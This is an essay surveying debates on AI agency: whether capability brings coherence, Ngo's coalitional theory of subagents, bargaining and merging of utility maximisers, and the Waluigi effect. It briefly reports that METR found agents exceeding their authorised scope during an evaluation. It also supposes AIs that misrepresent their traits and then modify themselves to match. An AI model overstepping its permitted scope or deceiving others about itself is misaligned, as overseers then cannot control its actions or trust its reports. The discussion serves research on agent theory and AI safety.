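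The pseudonymous AI writer 1a3orn makes a similar point about the idea that models "like" completing tasks. A model that liked tasks as people like things would try to get more of them, perhaps by persuading its users to provide them. 1a3orn sees little sign of this and thinks models mostly seem to try to do whatever their current instructions require. Another researcher disagreed, citing his team's experiments with o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which neither instruction-following nor confusion fully explained the models' behaviour. He also expected models trained on weeks-long tasks to develop longer-term concerns.

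An agent that stays on task can still exceed its authorised scope, as METR (August 2026) found when it investigated agents that had done so during an evaluation. An agent can do this because it has a goal of its own, or because it pursues the assigned result too single-mindedly. Researchers could distinguish these causes by changing the assignment and checking whether the unauthorised behaviour changes with it.

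### A coherent process without a coherent mind

1a3orn also doubts the general idea that making AI more capable will make it more coherent. By "coherent", 1a3orn means that an agent has no conflicting drives and acts for the same purposes at all times. People who want to become more capable earn money, study useful subjects or make powerful friends. People who want to become more coherent might take a long holiday to work out what they really want. These are very different activities, and pursuing coherence can take up a whole life without producing much else.

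Agents may not become more coherent as they become more capable, because capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, while coherence requires an agent to understand and change itself. An agent has limited time to think, so it has to choose between the two. Children and language models also learn a vast number of habits from others before they can examine any of them, and untangling those habits later may be extremely hard. 1a3orn admits that none of this is conclusive. An argument that started from an abstract notion of intelligence, and that experiments had connected to real minds, would count for more, but 1a3orn knows of none.

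The finding that more capable models state more consistent preferences is probably the closest to a counterexample, but it concerns answers to forced choices. An agent could answer all of those consistently and still have drives that conflict when it acts. The time horizons show that models can act consistently for longer, though only on one task at a time. So 1a3orn's claim still seems right for the kind of coherence it describes.

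The best reply, which 1a3orn partly anticipated, is to look for coherence in the whole process that carries out a task. One commenter said that tasks, not minds, demand coherence. Designing a new drug takes thousands of actions in several fields, and the project will fail unless those actions support one another. Whatever completes the job must therefore behave rather like an agent that wants the drug, at least until the job is done. The process might include a model with many conflicting habits, its instructions and notes, some software tests, and a second model that checks the work. The o4-mini experiment is a simple example, since averaging 32 answers gave a more consistent result than the model could produce in one.

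1a3orn found this more plausible than the claim about minds, though not inevitable, and thought it would change what people should worry about. Many accounts of AI risk concern goals that training leaves inside a model, which every copy would share. If coherence belongs to the process, the goal may depend just as much on the instructions and the other parts of the system, which people can inspect and change much more easily. The commenter thought a capable mind would eventually become coherent as well, because drives with long-term aims would gradually get control of the rest. 1a3orn answered that training data and surroundings usually shape a mind more than its existing drives do, and may well reward short-term habits instead.

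## What could replace the single ideal agent?

A mind with many conflicting drives still has to act, so a theory of agency could start with how those drives produce a decision. Ngo is now trying to develop such a theory, which he calls coalitional agency. In this theory, an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent may consist of smaller ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed something similar in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. But Ngo hopes to make the idea mathematical, which is surprising because he had doubted that intelligence has a simple theory.

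### What Ngo changed his mind about

Ngo announced his change of view in a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (August 2025), an essay about the theoretical study of agents. Altair couldn't see how experiments would help him, partly because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. A critic answered that Altair could test his theories on people and on today's language models. The critic also quoted Ngo's old reply to the story about the astronomers, in which Ngo had treated analogies with physics as a symptom of realism about rationality.

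Ngo responded that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had described in 2018, though he would have to reread the post to say exactly how close. He now thinks people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

Ngo still thinks that we can learn little about real agents by studying ones with unlimited computing power. But he has become more optimistic about agent foundations as the study of how idealised agents interact. Logical induction, for example, treats a reasoner as a market in which many simple traders bet on mathematical statements. Ngo had thought of it as research on the limit of perfect intelligence, and later decided that he had overlooked the market. So he now expects to find a simple theory of agency, but doesn't think it will be expected utility maximisation.

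He wants the theory to be "scale-free", meaning it should apply equally to the drives within a person, the whole person, and companies, countries and civilisations. He has since argued that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on AI safety.

One commenter doubted that agency is the same at every scale. The parts of an animal's body survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation among them, while members of a community can prosper at each other's expense. Developers also usually train a language model as a single unit. These are good reasons to expect less conflict within individuals than between them. The same mathematics might still describe both individuals and communities, as long as it allows for different amounts of conflict.

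### Goals, beliefs and habits

Ngo accepts that expected utility maximisation is useful in game theory and microeconomics, and for one-off choices between fixed options, but he thinks it is much less useful for agents that keep learning. One problem is that it treats goals and beliefs as entirely separate, whereas real agents build both out of the same concepts. For example, when the medieval believer decides that souls don't exist, he loses both a belief and a goal.

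The ideal agent model also fits learned habits badly. Agents often discover by trial and error that something works, long before they know why. A cook may let her dough rest because her bread was better when she did, without knowing what resting does. We could say that she believes resting improves bread and wants good bread, but this mostly restates the habit. Ngo thinks reinforcement learning is a better model of how agents acquire such habits, although theorists have made slow progress in explaining reinforcement learning in general.

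He turns to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, for an account of how beliefs and goals develop together. It extends predictive coding, which describes the brain as a stack of layers. The lowest layer predicts sensory input, and each higher layer predicts the one below it. Some puzzle pictures look like random blotches until someone tells you there is a dog in them, and afterwards you can't stop seeing it. According to predictive coding, this happens because your expectation of a dog influences the layers that recognise shapes.

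In active inference, an agent whose prediction conflicts with its senses can either revise the prediction or act to make it true. For example, someone who strongly predicts that her hand will be around a cup can make this true by reaching for the cup. On this account, a goal is a belief so rigid that acting on the world is easier than giving the belief up. One of Ngo's commenters pointed out that many biases and addictions would also count as goals under this definition.

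Active inference represents an agent's goals as probabilities of outcomes. If we treat the logarithm of each probability as a utility, and ignore the value of gathering information, the agent maximises expected utility. For example, an agent that gives tea a probability of 0.8 and coffee 0.2 has utilities of ln 0.8 = −0.22 for tea and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for coffee, so it prefers tea.

Game theorists can analyse two agents that bargain with or deceive each other, but as far as Ngo knows, active inference has no equivalent for two goals that compete within one agent. He thinks this matters because the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal. He therefore proposes to divide the agent into subagents. How finely we divide it depends on how consistent we require each subagent to be. A very consistent subagent may contain only some beliefs and desires about a single object, while a less consistent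 one may be a whole ideology.

### Ten cakes for Alice and Bob

Suppose two expected utility maximisers want to merge into a single agent. The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that, under some reasonable-looking assumptions, the merged agent has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

Ngo illustrates the trouble with this using cake. Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and value every cake as much as the last. Say there are ten cakes, and Alice gets *a* of them. If the weights are *w*ₐ for Alice and *w*ᵦ for Bob, the merged agent's utility is:

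U = *w*ₐ × *a* + *w*ᵦ × (10 − *a*) = 10*w*ᵦ + (*w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ) × *a*

If Alice's weight is even slightly larger, each cake she gets raises the total, so she gets all ten. If Bob's is larger, he gets them all. If the weights are equal, *a* drops out of the formula and the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them. Multiplying the two utilities gives a different result:

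| Alice's cakes | Bob's cakes | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 5 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The product is highest when Alice and Bob get five each. Economists have long solved bargaining problems by maximizing this product. Scott Garrabrant, who helped develop logical induction, uses the same rule in a theory he calls geometric rationality. In *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational*, he acknowledges that his theory conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's and rejects their independence axiom.

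To see why he has to, suppose the ten cakes come in a box that has to go to one person. Call it A if Alice gets the box and B if Bob does. The merged agent multiplies the number of cakes Alice can expect by the number Bob can expect. A scores 10 × 0 = 0 and B scores 0 × 10 = 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. A fair coin toss gives each of them five cakes on average and scores 5 × 5 = 25, so the agent strictly prefers the toss to either A or B. Now mix each option with A in equal parts:

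½A + ½A = Alice certainly gets the box

½B + ½A = a fair coin toss

According to the independence axiom, an agent that is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between these two mixtures. This agent prefers the toss, so it violates the axiom. An expected utility maximiser could never prefer the toss, because the average of two utilities can't be higher than both of them.

The violation matters because, as *On the Independence Axiom* notes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory relies heavily on independence. The violation also seems to make the agent exploitable. If the coin lands in Alice's favour, the product is zero again, so the agent should be willing to pay for another toss, and then another. Garrabrant replies that rational agents should be able to commit to fairness through an earlier agreement. If they keep the agreement, they accept the result of the first toss. Thornley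 uses the same kind of commitment to protect agents with incomplete preferences.

We could instead save the axiom by counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. Winning the box in a fair toss would then be a different outcome from being given it, and could have a higher utility. But as Ngo found with world-trajectories, a utility function can fit any behaviour if we describe outcomes in enough detail. Another critic thinks multiplying utilities is a useful rule for governing groups, but we shouldn't call the results a group's preferences. Whether we should depends partly on whether Alice and Bob have become one agent with unusual preferences or are still two agents with a contract. Ngo would probably say that every agent is a bit of both.

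### Is the example fair to expected utility?

The cake example depends on Alice and Bob valuing each additional cake as much as the last. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they got, a merged agent with equal weights would split the cakes evenly. An even split would be worth √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, while giving all ten cakes to one person would be worth √10 ≈ 3.2.

A commenter argued that the merger makes sense even if they value every cake equally. Suppose a daily budget buys twelve cakes for whoever lives nearer to that day's bakery, or eight for the other person, and each is equally likely to be nearer. If they split the budget, one gets six cakes and the other four, so each averages five. A merged agent that gives equal weight to both utilities spends the whole budget on the nearer person. Each then gets twelve cakes half the time, averaging six instead of five.

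Ngo accepted this, but thought the deal would collapse if the bargaining were slightly more realistic. Alice and Bob would both have a reason to lie about the cost of supplying them. If Bob learned he would never get more cake, he would want to leave. Alice's friends might also offer the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice ate them, so Bob's money would pay for her food.

A more general argument for merging starts from the idea that two AIs shouldn't accept a deal if another deal would be better for both. The deals that remain are roughly those that maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. The AIs should therefore choose one of these deals and merge into a single expected utility maximiser.

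Ngo replied by comparing the merger to a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. They will sometimes undo each other's work because they haven't had time to talk. They could avoid this if the wife made every decision and took her husband's wishes into account. But once she had that much power, she would have little reason to keep considering his wishes, and he would be unwise to rely on her doing so. Ngo thinks agents who can't fully trust each other may sensibly accept some waste, as democracies do, to keep some power.

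AIs might establish trust in ways that people can't. Two AIs could watch the construction of a third, check that it runs a program they have agreed on, and hand over their resources to it. Ngo thinks this would work only if their own programs contained explicit utility functions, which most neural networks lack. Even then, an AI could falsely claim to have some trait, such as getting very angry without cake, and then alter itself to make the claim true before anyone checked.

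The commenter who raised this possibility also worried that if expected utility maximisers can merge easily, humans and other agents may feel pressure to join the winning side by becoming maximisers before they understand their own values. Ngo agreed that one could see his research as an attempt to avoid this by finding ways for agents with complicated values to cooperate as well as maximisers do.

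### Markets, auctions and votes

Alice and Bob need a way to make decisions that works even if either might lie. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by following it honestly. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice sorts the cakes into two piles and Bob takes whichever he prefers, she does best to put five in each, and neither has to reveal anything about their utilities.

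Agents also can't agree in advance on what to do in every situation, so Ngo suggests that they bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. They might divide responsibility for different kinds of decision, take votes, or let one subagent choose which of the others decides. But a decision procedure doesn't obviously have beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo tries to solve this by using different procedures for predictions, actions and values.

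He suggests using a market to combine the subagents' predictions. Suppose a contract pays one token if it rains tomorrow, and currently costs 0.6 tokens. A subagent that thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 can expect to make 0.2 tokens by buying one, and its purchases will push up the price. Subagents that predict badly lose tokens and therefore influence. A subagent that notices an inconsistency between two prices can also profit by trading on the difference. A more common method averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones, but then a subagent may gain by misrepresenting its confidence.

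Actions are harder to handle this way. A subagent can profit by predicting any part of a complicated plan, but it needs control over every part to make the plan happen. Ngo therefore suggests an auction for the right to carry out a plan and receive whatever reward it earns. A subagent that expects a reward of 8 but wins with an exaggerated bid of 12 can expect to lose 4. A commenter noted that a subagent might still overbid to mislead its rivals and gain more later.

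A market can't pay out on disagreements about values, because no later event will show which subagent was right. Ngo suggests a vote in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose one subagent wants to work all night, another wants to go to bed, and each has half the votes. If each values its own choice at 10 and the other's at 0, each can expect 5. If both value working until midnight at 7, they can do better by switching their votes to that. Larger groups of subagents can form through a series of such compromises. Ngo admits that this process also rewards subagents for starting with extreme demands to win concessions.

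He conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination. If so, the market prices would be the whole agent's beliefs, and the vote results would be its goals. He calls all this vague and tentative, and he hasn't proved the conjecture. The language models seemed to switch between several rankings, but this is only weak evidence of subagents that vote this way, since the models did the same with questions of fact.

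### When do subagents gain by joining?

The most rigorous work on these ideas so far is by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Following active inference, they treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the logarithm of each probability as the agent's utility. They combine several agents into a group by multiplying their probabilities:

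P(*o*) = P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × … / Z

Here P(*o*) is the group's probability for outcome *o*, each β is the weight of one member, and the weights add up to 1. Dividing by Z makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this method adds up the members' utilities as Harsanyi required. The group samples from the outcomes according to their probabilities, so it doesn't always choose the one with the highest total.

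A member benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. To see how everyone can benefit, suppose a person has two subagents with equal weight, which have these probabilities for how she will spend the evening:

| | Dinner with friends | Work | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Second subagent | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
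| Group | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For work, the formula gives √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 before dividing by Z, which is 0.919 here. The group is more certain about dinner than either subagent, because each almost rules out the other's alternative. The first subagent's average utility under its own probabilities is 0.899 × ln 0.899 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.001 × ln 0.001 = −0.33. It rises to −0.20 under the group's probabilities, and the second subagent gains just as much. If they averaged their probabilities instead, each subagent's average utility would fall to −0.56.

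Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never make some subagents better off without making others worse off. They also prove that two subagents with different beliefs can't both gain if there are only two possible outcomes, because the group's probabilities always lie between theirs. If both favour tea over coffee, for example, the one that favours it more strongly will get less tea than it would alone. With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain in some cases, but some sets of subagents can't all gain whatever weights they use.

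A subagent that "gains" in this sense may not get more of what it wants. The subagent in the example gains because the group more reliably does what the subagent already expected. Lee and colleagues justify this measure by noting that developers train language models to assign high probability to text. But that training rewards accurate predictions, and a model can predict the next word well without preferring that its predictions come true.

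Some of the theorems are about scale. If we replace a subagent with smaller ones that combine to form it, the group's distribution stays the same, as a scale-free theory would require. But a subagent can gain by joining a group while one of its parts loses. We can also split any agent into as many distinct subagents as we like, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the real subagents inside a neural network. Shah makes a similar point about utility functions.

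The paper also analyses the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful makes it easier to bring out a hostile character. The effect is named after the villainous opposite of Nintendo's hero Luigi. Suppose training gives more weight to a benevolent component of the model, "Luigi", but the model's overall behaviour has to stay almost the same. Then, unless a component that agrees with Luigi loses weight, one that opposes him must gain weight to cancel out the extra benevolence. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a given small change to the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him reduces the probability of bad outcomes by more than reinforcing Luigi alone does. The proof uses an approximation that works only for small changes.

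The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that behaviour stays almost the same. Developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change, though they often limit how far it can move from the original. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline, and say that the components in their mathematics needn't correspond to any circuit or character in a real model.

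### Would one subagent take over?

One critic, who prefers the standard theory, argued that a coalition would be unstable because its members could choose a leader at random. The leader would pursue its own goals, turning the coalition into an expected utility maximiser. Members that cooperate closely might also gradually lose their independence. The critic thinks we should understand a highly optimised agent as something like a Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small, specialised organisms that work together so well that most people take it for a single jellyfish.

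Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is usually very wasteful. In the late-night example, each subagent can expect 5 from a random leader and 7 from the compromise. He accepted that coalitions sometimes collapse into dictatorships, as countries do, but thought countries that avoid this tend to overtake those that don't. Another commenter expected this advantage to disappear once AI can do most work, because a dictator will no longer need a productive population.

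The reply about waste is a good answer to random leadership, but it doesn't rule out a merger that maximises the sum of the subagents' utilities. The merged agent would also choose the compromise, because 7 + 7 is more than 10 + 0. Ngo has to rely on the subagents' inability to trust each other to explain why they would avoid such a merger. The strength of his case therefore depends on how much the parts of a single mind can hide from one another. Parts of the same neural network may be able to read each other's goals much more easily than two separate AIs could.

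A coalition also has to keep its promises without anyone to enforce them. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that an agent has reason to honour its past selves' commitments, because its future selves might otherwise ignore the ones it makes now. He also thinks this becomes easier as an agent grows more capable. An adult can easily afford most of what she wanted as a child, and he hopes that AIs will treat humans similarly, though he acknowledges the danger of wishful thinking. The argument seems weakest when a commitment was based on a serious mistake, since keeping it may then require a large sacrifice.

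### Is AIXI still the right standard?

The same critic defended AIXI, a mathematical agent that always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs infinite computing power, but he thought it was still the right standard for judging agents we can build. He thought subagents might be useful, but only as a means for a mind to form accurate beliefs and achieve its goals. He also noted that some useful agents don't seem to have subagents. A simple chess program keeps its model of the game separate from its way of scoring positions, and a program that approximates AIXI has learned to play a variety of games from scratch.

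Ngo accepts that the division into subagents has to stop somewhere. He expects the lowest-level subagents to be very limited, such as one that controls a hand for about a second. It might assign a utility of 1 to picking up a cup, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over. He is willing to call this a utility maximiser, but it is very different from a machine that makes long-term plans for the whole world.

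Ngo also agrees that coalitional agents would become more like AIXI as they approached perfection. He compares this limit to Stockfish, a chess program that calculates far enough ahead to safely make moves that go against all the usual advice. An agent that could plan this precisely in the real world would not need subagents with different points of view. He thinks that even AIs far more intelligent than humans will fall well short of this.

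Until then, an agent may benefit from subagents that use different concepts. Suppose one subagent comes up with a clever and complicated plan for making money. Another may be unable to find the mistake but still object that plans like this usually fail. If we forced both to use a single set of concepts, we might lose the second one's knowledge, much as two political parties that merge may neglect things that one of them cared about.

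The critic then asked whether this was only a claim about structure, since coalitions might just be a reliable way to approximate an agent with clear beliefs and goals. Ngo replied that nobody knows what it would mean to approximate such an agent in realistic conditions, because the standard theory doesn't allow agents to learn new concepts. The critic later became less confident that the standard theory of probability and belief is a complete account of intelligence, but still wasn't convinced that coalitional agency was the right alternative.

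### Would a coalition be safer?

If Ngo is right, an AI may resist turning into a squiggle maximiser because its existing goals have enough bargaining power to protect themselves. Squiggle maximisers would be a special case in which the drive towards simpler goals overpowers everything else. People might also influence the bargaining from outside. For example, a subagent that cares about humans and could warn them if the others were planning something harmful might gain influence over the AI's behaviour from this threat alone.

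This assumes that subagents understand their situation well enough to make and respond to threats, which Ngo admits is speculative. The assumption is more plausible for a subagent that amounts to a whole worldview than for one that picks up cups.

One commenter thought the theory would be a poor basis for designing safe AI even if it were true. People who build a powerful agent want to know that its goals will stay the same as it learns. That would be difficult to prove for an agent made up of imperfectly rational agents, because conflict between them is hard to predict. The commenter conceded that no existing theory of agents with limited computing power provides such a proof either, but thought other approaches were more likely to lead to one.
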